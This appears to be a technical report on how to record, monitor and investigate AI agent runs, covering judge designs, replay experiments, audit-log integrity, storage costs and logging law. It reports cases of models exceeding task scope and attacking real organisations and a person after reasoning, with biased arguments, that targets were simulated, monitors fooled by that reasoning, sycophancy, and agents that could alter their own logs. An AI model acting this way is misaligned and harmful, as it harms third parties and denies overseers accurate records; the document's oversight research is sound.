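The browser results are better, since neither judge raised a false alarm, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. Someone would have to decide what to do with those. The file set had only one harmless run, too few to measure false alarms.

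### Two separate verdicts or one combined judge

An ideal judge would never do worse with more information, so the obvious design is to give one judge everything. In the next table, "either" means that a run counts as flagged if the trajectory judge or the state judge flagged it.

| | Trajectory judge | State judge | Combined judge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop harms caught, of 61 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
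| File harms caught, of 44 | 30 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Browser harms caught, of 22 | 5 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Desktop false alarms, of 86 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 15 |

By Setia and colleagues' counts, the combined judge missed fewer harms than the state judge in two of the three sets. It missed more only in the browser set, where it missed two and the state judge missed one. In their abstract, however, they write that the combined judge missed more harm than the state judge.

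Setia and colleagues have much stronger evidence that the combined judge investigated less. On the same 150 desktop runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls and the state judge averaged 24.1. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. They conclude that a judge given an account of what happened stops checking it. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge passed the run despite having the same tools. Part of the drop may be efficiency, though, because a judge can use the trajectory to decide where to look, and the combined judge caught slightly more harm overall with about half the calls.

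The results slightly favour separate verdicts over the combined judge. On the desktop runs, separate verdicts caught five more harms, with one more false alarm. In each of the other sets, the difference was a single run. When GPT-4.1 judged half of the desktop runs, separate verdicts caught 25 of 30 harms and the combined judge caught 23.

Separate verdicts cost more than a combined one. With DeepSeek, the state judge alone cost about 3.6 cents per desktop run, compared with 2.1 cents for the combined judge. With GPT-4.1, the costs were 51 and 27 cents. Separate verdicts also require the trajectory judge's response, which adds to the cost. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of tests, rather than continuously, to find harms that the existing fixed checks miss, then writing new checks for those harms.

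Separate verdicts also let reviewers see when the judges disagree. On the desktop set, they disagreed on 24 of 147 runs, and 14 of those were harmful, so these would be good runs to send to a person. Even when they agreed, the judges were wrong in 15% of runs, mostly because both had missed the harm.

A small experiment suggests that judges given state evidence may also be less sensitive to how the trajectory describes an action. In 30 runs of two tasks, the harmful command and its effect stayed the same while the wording around it varied. The trajectory judge caught 4 of 6 harms with one wording and 1 of 6 with another, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and all of it came from one task. The state judge, which never received the wording, caught all 30 harms. The combined judge also caught all 30, so access to the state may protect a judge from the effects of wording even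 when it also reads the trajectory.

### Fixed checks alongside a judge

Giving a judge more evidence won't help if it doesn't apply the relevant rule. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash full transcripts of agents' runs and the code of the software checks that look for forbidden actions. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the checks had found. When the researchers added the logs kept by the services the agents had used, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none. Human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged each run, agreed with the software on all 12.

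The comparison includes only violations that the software found, so it can't show what a judge might add. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that. Of the 6,015 harmful runs by coding agents that it identified, fixed rules about commands and state changes caught 70%, and a model judge caught the other 30%. The judge's share included runs in which the agent changed nothing on the computer and only advised the user to do something harmful.

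*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed checks with a model that judges screenshots from phone agents. One check detects changes in the size, owner or modification time of system files, which can reveal an altered setting that never appears on the screen. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, adding the checks raised accuracy from 60.2% to 71.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, but left it at 60.8% with GPT-4o. The method works on Android but is harder to use on closed systems such as iOS, where outsiders have less access to the phone's state.

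### When the evidence changes or never existed

A state check shows the environment only as it is at the time of the check. Suppose an agent leaks information by emailing a group that includes an outside address, and an administrator removes that address before a reviewer looks. The current member list will no longer show the leak, so the reviewer needs the list as it was when the agent sent the message.

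Software that inspects the state can also alter it. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. To score a run, τ-bench resets the database, carries out the correct solution and compares the result with what the agent left. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. Chen's harness scored each run again after it had ended, so the second score compared the correct solution with itself. Across 4,320 runs, the agents appeared to succeed 94.3% of the time. When Chen repeated their recorded tool calls on a clean database, the figure fell to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. Here the log exposed an error in the state, and Chen could correct the scores because the harness had kept the tool calls.

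Comparing two copies also misses anything that changed and changed back. Suppose the pharmacy agent alters a delivery address, sends a parcel and then restores the address. Both copies show the same address, so only a record of each write or of the parcel would show what happened.

It can also be unclear who made a change. In one of the runs that Setia and colleagues counted as a miss for the state judge, the judge had found the suspicious entries but concluded that they were there before the agent started. The researchers think the judge was probably right and the label wrong.

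Some actions don't change the state. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on business software and normally checks their work by querying that software. For tasks that only look something up, its checker has to rely on a record of the agent's final message, taking the answer from it and comparing that with the correct one.

Speech has the same problem. If the pharmacy agent reads one patient's prescriptions aloud to another, the prescriptions don't change. The database may log that the agent opened the file, but not what it told the caller. If the agent ignores slurred speech and places the order, the database will contain an ordinary refill. A robot arm that narrowly misses someone's head may also leave the room unchanged, so an investigator would need video, sensor data or a witness to learn of it.

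## Reconstructing what an agent perceived after an incident

Investigators can check the environment to see what an agent changed, but they also have to explain why it made those changes. To do that, they usually have to work back from the harm to what the agent perceived, using records kept for other purposes.

### Five questions, in order

Suppose a woman phones the pharmacy about an antibiotic and mentions that she is allergic to penicillin. The agent orders amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and she has a reaction. An investigator can trace the information about her allergy from the phone call to the order.

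| Question | Record that can answer it | Likely fault if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the information in the world? | Witnesses, other systems' records, the environment state at the time | None in perception, because there was nothing to perceive |
| Did a sensor capture it? | Raw capture, such as a phone-line recording | Microphone, camera or phone line |
| Did it reach the model? | Model input at the step in question | Harness |
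| Did the model use it? | Replay, with the agent's written reasoning as weaker evidence | Model |
| Did the action follow? | Tool calls with their results, and the environment state | Model, harness or tool |

For a text agent, the "sensor" is the tool that fetched the file or web page. If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the model can't have ignored the information, so it makes sense to answer those first. The model may still be at fault for not asking about allergies.

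A missing record can lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the system, as in the earlier pharmacy call. Suppose a noise filter removed the woman's words because a lorry was passing. If the pharmacy kept the phone-line recording but not the model's input, the investigator may conclude that the model ignored her. If the model did receive her words but the pharmacy kept only an ASR transcript that missed them, the investigator may blame the phone line.

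The fifth question mattered in one of the incidents Anthropic reviewed in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its test target unreachable. It recognised this and issued a command to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a misconfigured harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. A list of its tool calls without their results would make it look as if the model had decided to stop and then carried on anyway.

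### From the immediate error to its causes

Answering these questions shows where information was lost, but not why. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, an approach they borrow from safety-critical fields. Aviation investigators, for example, trace an unsafe act back through the conditions that preceded it, then through supervision and the organisation.

The most remote causes of an incident are system factors, such as training and the harness, which stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. One such factor can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause this. An investigator could not have worked that out from the log of one conversation, and would have needed documentation of the training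 and access to the system.

Contextual factors, such as the available tools, are specific to a task or setting. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history, but gives generic advice when the service limits how often it can do so. The advice alone would look careless, so an investigator needs information about the tool, including its limits and errors, to find the cause.

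Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes. Investigators look for them in activity logs, which can include prompts, reasoning and browser history. Because these errors come last in the chain leading to the harm, a review that stops at them will nearly always blame the model.

The pharmacy case could involve all three. The noise filter is a system factor, the lorry is a contextual one, and ordering an antibiotic without asking about allergies is a cognitive error. Different people would have to fix each one. Ezell and colleagues accept that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart, and want investigators to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy.

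They also distinguish what an incident report should include from what developers and deployers should retain and give to investigators on request. Existing incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, although it may explain the incident. The distinction is useful for sound and images too. A report can mention that the caller stated her allergy without including her voice, but an investigator who doubts the report needs the recording.

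### Running the model again

Whether the model used a piece of information is the hardest of the five questions to answer from a log. The agent's explanation may omit what influenced it. In Rahman and colleagues' simulated houses, agents often left out the arrows on the floor that had influenced them. Replay tests this more directly by running the model again on recorded inputs.

An unchanged replay shows how often the model does the same thing from the same point. If it orders amoxicillin in 90 of 100 replays, the original order was typical of that model with that input. If it never does, the original order may have been a rare outcome, or the record may lack something that affected the model. For example, when Zhang and Yang rebuilt the server's cache, the agents never chose the wrong recipient, so an investigator who replayed one of those runs from the saved text would find nothing wrong.

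In an altered replay, the investigator changes one input and keeps the rest the same. They could restore the sentence about the allergy, which the noise filter had removed, and compare how often the model orders amoxicillin:

effect = P(order | altered input) − P(order | original input).

If the rate falls from 90% to 5%, the missing sentence explains most of these orders, and the pharmacy should fix the filter. If it stays near 90%, the model would probably have ignored the allergy anyway.

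Replaying an incident requires the exact model input, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any images at the size the model received. It also requires the same model version and settings, such as how much randomness the model uses and how long it may reason. A newer model can't replace the original. Anthropic tried newer models on its old transcripts, but warned that a model that takes over partway through another model's actions may not show how it would have behaved from the start.

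Tool responses are also hard to replay, because the recorded ones fit only until the replayed model does something different. If it asks the caller a new question, the log contains no answer, so the investigator has to invent one. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, both used AI models to simulate tool responses in their 2026 inquiries.

Even with a perfect record, rerunning a model may not reproduce its original output. Models normally choose each token by a weighted random draw. The output can still vary with this randomness turned off, because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the run may diverge.

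A single run can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. This looked like good judgement, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. An investigator who ran ten such replays would have a 57% chance of seeing no stops.

An investigator needs more replays to detect a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 40%, they need about 20 replays of each version. For a fall from 45% to 40%, they need about 1,500 of each.

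Editing the record can also affect a replay apart from the content of the edit. Anthropic inserted different statements into the internal model's reasoning at the point where it had originally stopped. The model stopped in every replay when told the situation was real, and in none when told it was simulated. But a neutral statement also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% without an edit to 14%. That rise may be partly chance, but a neutral edit is still a fairer comparison than the untouched record.

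### Evidence that the surroundings were real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had to establish what evidence the models had that they were acting on real systems. Their prompts included the false statement that they had no internet access, which made the mistake more understandable.

For the most serious incident, Anthropic showed each tool output separately to new instances of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The new instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the evidence as simulated in 72% of its actions and did not address the question in the other 27%.

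Bias may not explain the whole gap, since nobody asked the model this question during the incident, and a good simulation would also look real out of context. But the model could evidently recognise signs of a real system in the outputs it had received. If Anthropic had kept only the tool calls and the reasoning, it could not have made this comparison, and the claim that the system was simulated would have been much harder to challenge.

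Anthropic then altered the evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs of a real system changed the model's written reasoning more than its actions. The reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model still went ahead in about 45%, as it had before. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

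Replay pointed to a different cause for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company.

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit prohibition in the user's message | 0% |

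Opus 4.7 evidently assumed it had permission, so more proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A developer who treated both incidents as failures to recognise reality would choose the wrong fix for this one.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on when Anthropic questioned it. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. Questioning the model only at the end would therefore give a poor idea of what it recognised when it made its decision. To ask about that moment, an investigator needs the model input from that point.

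The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described its answer as a private note.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, one tool found a signal that the environment was real. But the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

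The inquiry led Anthropic to criticise itself for drawing strong conclusions in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### What AISI learned by editing a summary

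In AISI's tests, by contrast, internet access was deliberately open. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, so the first sign came from outside the agents' logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

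AISI (2026) published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the transcript of the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a software project, and compacted it just before a key event. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. This imitated a run in which the model had come across that information earlier. Finally, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions.

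With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model had therefore received the information and could use it to answer a question, but didn't act on it. The original transcript alone could not have revealed this gap, because nobody had questioned the model during the run.

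The result with the explicit prohibition should be interpreted with care because the edited summary contradicted itself and, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, limits on a task would often come in a system or user prompt. The prohibition's position may also have weakened it. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, a reminder of the task's scope made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of replays when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI's summary could have been dozens of turns old by the time the model acted.

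Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether the model's reasons followed from its evidence. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid reason, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably not all favour the same conclusion, so the pattern supports their view that the drive to finish the task biased the model's reasoning. They could judge the reasons only because they knew what the model had found in the project.

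Five other models often attacked in replays despite answering that the attack would cause real harm. For three of them, the mismatch between their answers and their actions was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real. An investigator should therefore ask several different questions before treating a model's answer as evidence of what it understood.

Replay may become less useful as models get better at detecting it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it so often recognised the simulation. In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Astra's reasoning correctly identified the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. If a model can tell that a replay is fake, its behaviour in the replay may not show how it would treat evidence of a real environment.

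In the larger test, recent Claude models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5 but more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may partly explain the improvement.

Both organisations had the models' full reasoning and could still run the models, but many outside investigators would have neither advantage. The organisations were also working with text, which is easy to store and feed back to a model. If the pharmacy deletes its call audio, nobody can rerun a speech-to-speech model on the original call. A synthetic voice reading the transcript would be a different input, without the caller's tone, her hesitations or the sound of the lorry.

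### Finding the step where a run went wrong

An investigator has to choose a step at which to start a replay. In research on failure attribution, a person or model reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify the step that caused the failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recounts that the best of three initial methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from groups of agents. Long-context models also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a collection of traces annotated by people. These results come from early methods and don't measure what current models can do.

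Better models won't solve the whole problem, because a text log may omit the cause, as with the misread worksheet grade, which was visible only in a screenshot.

In some runs, a change at any one of several steps would also have prevented the harm. In the case of Anthropic's internal research model, the test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. The model looked for the target, reached the internet, debated at length whether it was real and decided that it was a replica. It then attacked systems belonging to other organisations.

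Anthropic replayed this run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started from the discovery that the target was down, but within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started from the later debate about the internet.

The replays with the added instruction suggest that having a way to quit when the target went down would have prevented the later harm. The original log has no step where that option was withheld, because the set-up never included it. Someone who had to name a single step would probably choose the one where the model decided that the internet was a replica. The model repeated that error in 75% of replays of the debate.

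## What to record, in what detail and at what cost

Anthropic and AISI could replay their agents' runs because they still had what the models had read. A developer has to choose what to keep before knowing which run will go wrong. A good way to choose is to start from the questions reviewers will have to answer.

### What monitoring, audits and incident reviews need

| Task | Question | Evidence needed | Runs to cover |
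|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Should someone stop this run? | Cues that separate harm from normal use, in time to act | All, without necessarily storing them |
| Audit | How often does the agent or its monitor fail? | Full records of a representative sample | A random selection, including unflagged runs |
| Incident review | What happened in this run, and why? | The exact model input, plus enough raw capture to show what the model missed | Any run that could turn out to be harmful |

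Chan and colleagues point out that live monitoring doesn't require a stored log. A pharmacy that can't keep recordings could still run an audio monitor during its calls. The monitor has to decide immediately, so Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on the tools an agent may use.

A monitor also has to receive vocal cues early. *Does the Voice Matter?* examined the first turn at which annotators heard frustration in each of six patient calls. A monitor that read transcripts missed this first sign and classed the calls as calm. Six calls are too few to estimate a rate, but a pharmacy with such a monitor would intervene late or not at all. Adding a "sentiment" field from the speech recognition software may not help. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) reports that vendors document computing this field from the transcript.

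*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching what a log covers to the threat under examination. The paper is about benchmark tests, but the principle also applies to agents in use. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes databases, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search should miss as little as possible, since people can weed out false alarms by hand. An evaluator who wants to know what a behaviour leads to has to control both misses and false alarms. An auditor also needs unflagged runs, because flagged runs alone can't show how much the monitor misses.

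The question also determines which parts of a run the log must include. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's steps may be enough to look for signs of skill, but deciding whether it cheated also requires its full instructions and constraints. These can be hard to reconstruct because they may be split among the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider.

Their study of airline tasks in τ-bench shows how much this matters. They gave model judges the full prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the expected answer, then checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the agent's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. A reviewer with only the agents' steps and scores would have blamed the agents. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks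 that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was to be expected, since the search for faults began with tasks that nearly every agent failed.

An incident review needs the most detail and may need it for the longest time. Chan and colleagues warn that harm can emerge after an agent has finished its work, or after another agent has taken over its task and memory, so logs may have to last much longer than the agent.

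### A test of fidelity

A developer can measure how much worse a monitor performs when it reads a shorter record. The following test generalises experimental designs from published research, but it is not an established standard.

1. Collect fully recorded runs with known events of each kind that matters, along with harmless runs. Plant the events, or have people label them from the full record, because labels based on the reduced record would hide its losses.
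2. Derive the reduced record from each full one with the software in actual use, including its speech recognition, captioning, resizing and truncation.
3. Run the same monitor on both versions, with the same instructions, definition of harm and reasoning budget.
4. Use the harmless runs to set a flagging threshold for each version, so that both have the same false-alarm rate, such as 2%.
5. Compare the catches for each kind of event: loss = share caught with the full record − share caught with the reduced record.

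Setia and colleagues came close to this by keeping the judge the same and varying its evidence. Some of their precautions are worth copying. They used code to withhold evidence, so that a judge couldn't ignore the restriction, and they didn't tell the judge what kind of harm to look for. They excluded crashed runs, because every judge would get credit for calling them harmless, and they counted abstentions separately from verdicts.

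The monitor's instructions have to stay the same when a developer tests a change to the record, because they can matter as much as the record. Mohammadi gave a judge the same full view of an agent's steps and asked it to check either the process or the outcome. Among faults that left the agent's reply unchanged, the judge caught 31 percentage points more when checking the process (95% interval 24 to 38). A developer who changed the prompt and the record together could easily attribute that gain to the record.

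A worse record can look better when false-alarm rates differ. *Dude, where's my utterance?* (2025) tested software that detects collaborative problem-solving in conversations. It found 29.7% of the instances when people divided and transcribed the speech, and 34.2% when software did both. But the share of its detections that were correct fell from 70.4% to 60.1%, so it found more instances partly by flagging more passages. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real instance above a random other passage, fell from 0.744 to 0.679.

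Results for each kind of event matter because an average can hide a blind spot. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model with human raters on recordings with planted defects. In 41 of 48 combinations of defect and rating scale, the model and the raters did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the defect. They did differ significantly in the other seven, and the paper recommends keeping human spot checks for the combinations where the model misses defects.

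The effect of losing detail also depends on the monitor. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently and accurately three small open models estimated anxiety and depression scores from transcripts of 111 people's speech. With the least accurate automatic transcripts, the agreement between repeated runs of Llama 3.1 8B on anxiety fell from 0.75 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other two models remained consistent. The anxiety scores from one of them, Phi-4, matched people's questionnaires slightly better with those transcripts than with human ones (a correlation of 0.503 against 0.469). Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to the speech recognition software dropping "erm", which Phi-4 had over-interpreted as a sign of anxiety. A developer should therefore run the test several times and with more than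 one monitor.

The test needs a fairly large set of runs. Ten false alarms in 500 harmless runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 3.6%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of one kind of harmful event that the monitor catches would take about 100 such events, if it catches 12% of them only with the full record and 2% only with the reduced one. Most developers won't have 100 recorded examples of a rare harm, so they would have to plant most of them.

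If a test finds that a monitor performs as well on the summary as on the full record, that doesn't make it safe to delete the full record. If the monitor can't interpret tone of voice, removing the audio doesn't affect its performance, but an investigator might still need the recording. The test also covers only the kinds of event that someone thought to include.

### Storage for speech, text and screenshots

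| One hour of speech | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed audio, 24 kHz, 16-bit, mono | 24,000 samples × 2 bytes × 3,600 seconds | 172.8 MB |
| Compressed audio, 24 kbit/s | 3,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds | 10.8 MB |
| Transcript, 9,000 words | 9,000 × about 6 bytes | about 54 kB |

The compressed audio is 200 times the size of the transcript, but still small. If the pharmacy's agent spends 1,000 hours a month on the phone, a year of compressed recordings takes up about 130 GB. At an assumed price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost just over $3 a month, so the price of storage is a poor reason for a pharmacy to discard the recordings. Privacy is a better reason, and so is the time review takes, because a person needs about an hour to listen to an hour of audio.

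Compressed audio may still let a reviewer hear slurring, but it isn't the exact input needed for a replay unless the model received it in that form.

Text records about an agent's steps are smaller still. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes for each record of a transfer between context, transcript, memory and environment, or about 0.5 MB per thousand transfers. Writing a record typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 microseconds for a compaction, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. Checks that need their own model are much slower.

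These records contain identifiers, labels, hashes and pointers to the content, so the content itself takes up additional space. A harness can limit that space by saving each piece of text once. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 model calls with an average input of 50,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token. Saving every input in full would take 200 MB. If each call adds only 1,000 new tokens, the harness can save about 4 MB of text and an ordered list of the pieces in each input. An investigator could then rebuild every input exactly.

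Screenshots are much harder to store compactly. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers. A company with a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte of text records but hundreds of terabytes of images.

### What each way of keeping less would miss

Suppose the pharmacy's agent handles 10,000 six-minute calls a month, of which 100 are harmful. As in the earlier example, the monitor's log omits the decisive cue from 40 of the harmful calls, and the monitor flags 253 calls, including 55 harmful ones. The table shows how much the pharmacy would be storing after a year, and how many of a month's 100 harmful calls would still have audio half a year later.

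| What the pharmacy keeps | Stored after a year | Harmful calls that still have audio |
|---|---|---|
| All compressed audio, for a year | 130 GB | 100 |
| All compressed audio, for 30 days | 10.8 GB | 0 |
| Audio of flagged calls, for a year | 3.3 GB | about 55 |
| Audio of a random 1% of calls, for a year | 1.3 GB | about 1 |
| Transcripts only, for a year | 0.65 GB | 0 |
| Hashes of the audio, for a year | 4 MB | 0 |

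Keeping everything for a short time works well if harm is discovered quickly. A patient who receives the wrong medicine may complain within days, but one of Anthropic's incidents took about seven months to discover.

An event trigger saves the full record only when something suggests a problem. If the trigger is a monitor that reads transcripts, it misses whatever the transcripts leave out. It fails to save 45 harmful calls, including 39 of the 40 whose decisive cue was missing from the log, and for those the audio would have been most useful. The pharmacy could add triggers from outside the transcript, such as a complaint, a cancelled order or a query from a doctor. These arrive after the call, so they work only if the pharmacy has kept all its audio until then.

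Auditors can use a random sample of full records to estimate how often the ordinary log omits a decisive cue, if software selects the calls without regard to what happens in them. But a small sample is weak evidence about rare harm. If auditors find no missed harm in 300 sampled calls, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 calls in 10,000. The pharmacy could sample riskier calls more heavily, as long as it logs each call's chance of selection so that auditors can correct for the uneven sampling.

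Annotated transcripts keep only the sounds that someone thought to look for, and their words may be wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found substantial errors in every automatic transcript it examined, often in names and pronouns. Many of the wrong words sounded like the right ones and made sense in context, so human checkers would probably find them very hard to spot. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) found that language models correcting transcripts without the audio also introduce errors into passages that were right. A harness that corrects a transcript should therefore keep the original too.

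Cropping a screenshot to the area around the button the agent clicked will omit any warning elsewhere on the screen. Storing only the exact differences between frames loses nothing as long as the starting frame survives, but software that also ignores small changes to save space might discard a decimal point. A developer could also save each image at the size the model received. That would show what the agent could have read, but not what it missed because the harness shrank the image, so the developer should also keep the full-size capture for some runs.

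A hash is a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long, that software calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file changes its hash, but nobody can turn the hash back into the file. If the pharmacy deletes a recording and keeps its hash, it can use the hash to check whether a copy from somewhere else, such as the phone company, is identical to the original, but not to find out what the caller sounded like. A recompressed copy will fail this check even if it sounds the same.

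### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. It could damage the log by accident, for example by deleting old files to free up space. If developers score agents on their logs, training could also reward an agent for changing the log instead of doing better work.

An ordinary rollback can remove evidence because it restores an earlier state and cuts the failed attempt from the session history. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to keep approvals and audit records in a separate store that the agent can't modify. They also want the harness to write the records, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

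Their design links the records in a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next record. Someone who controls the whole store could still recalculate every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash should be kept somewhere they can't change it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that does this by publishing hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, the system detected edited, deleted and reordered records.

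A hash chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded, or show that a record was accurate when it was written. If the speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the chain will preserve the error.

A record from another party can expose some of these faults. A draft architecture submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, would have each participant in an interaction generate its own audit records and would let a third party log independently. The pharmacy's wholesaler, for instance, would have its own record of the order it received. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format with hash chaining and optional digital signatures. Its mandatory fields cover the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. These would help establish who did what, but they don't preserve what the agent perceived. Both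 documents are drafts rather than adopted standards.

### What tracing standards support for images and audio

OpenTelemetry, the tracing format that Shah and Kathrotia used for comparison, divides a run into spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, and for the arguments and results of tools. All are optional, and tracing software should leave out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. A default trace may therefore show which model ran, how many tokens it used and which tool it called, but not what the model received.

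OpenTelemetry recommends storing large or sensitive content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. A company can then let engineers read the traces without giving them access to, for example, recordings of patients' voices.

OpenTelemetry's format can represent images, audio and video. Its *LLM call examples* show that a log can contain the data itself, the address where the file is stored, or the ID of a file uploaded earlier. An address or ID is useless once the file is gone, and the file at an address may change. The media types in OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, a Python package, have no field for a hash or for how the harness resized an image. A developer who wants reviewers to know exactly what the model received would have to add both.

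The package can also lose content without stopping the agent. By default, it holds up to 20 uploads in a queue and drops new ones when the queue is full. If an upload raises an error, the package logs it and lets the application continue. This keeps a pharmacy's phone line working, but the record could have the most gaps during the busiest periods. The harness should count the uploads it attempts and completes, so that a reviewer can tell a lost recording from a call that never had one.

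The conventions are unfinished. They allow software to truncate messages, and they contain only a "TODO" where they should explain how to refer to externally stored content and how to record streamed data, which voice agents depend on. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Anyone who needs to read these logs years later should save a copy of the conventions with them.

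## Legal duties to keep and to delete records

Developers have to consider the law, as well as cost and usefulness, when deciding which records to keep. AI safety law will require some companies to keep logs for months, while privacy law may require them to delete the recordings those logs summarize.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I), or because of its use (Annex III). The Annex III uses include biometrics, hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

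| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |

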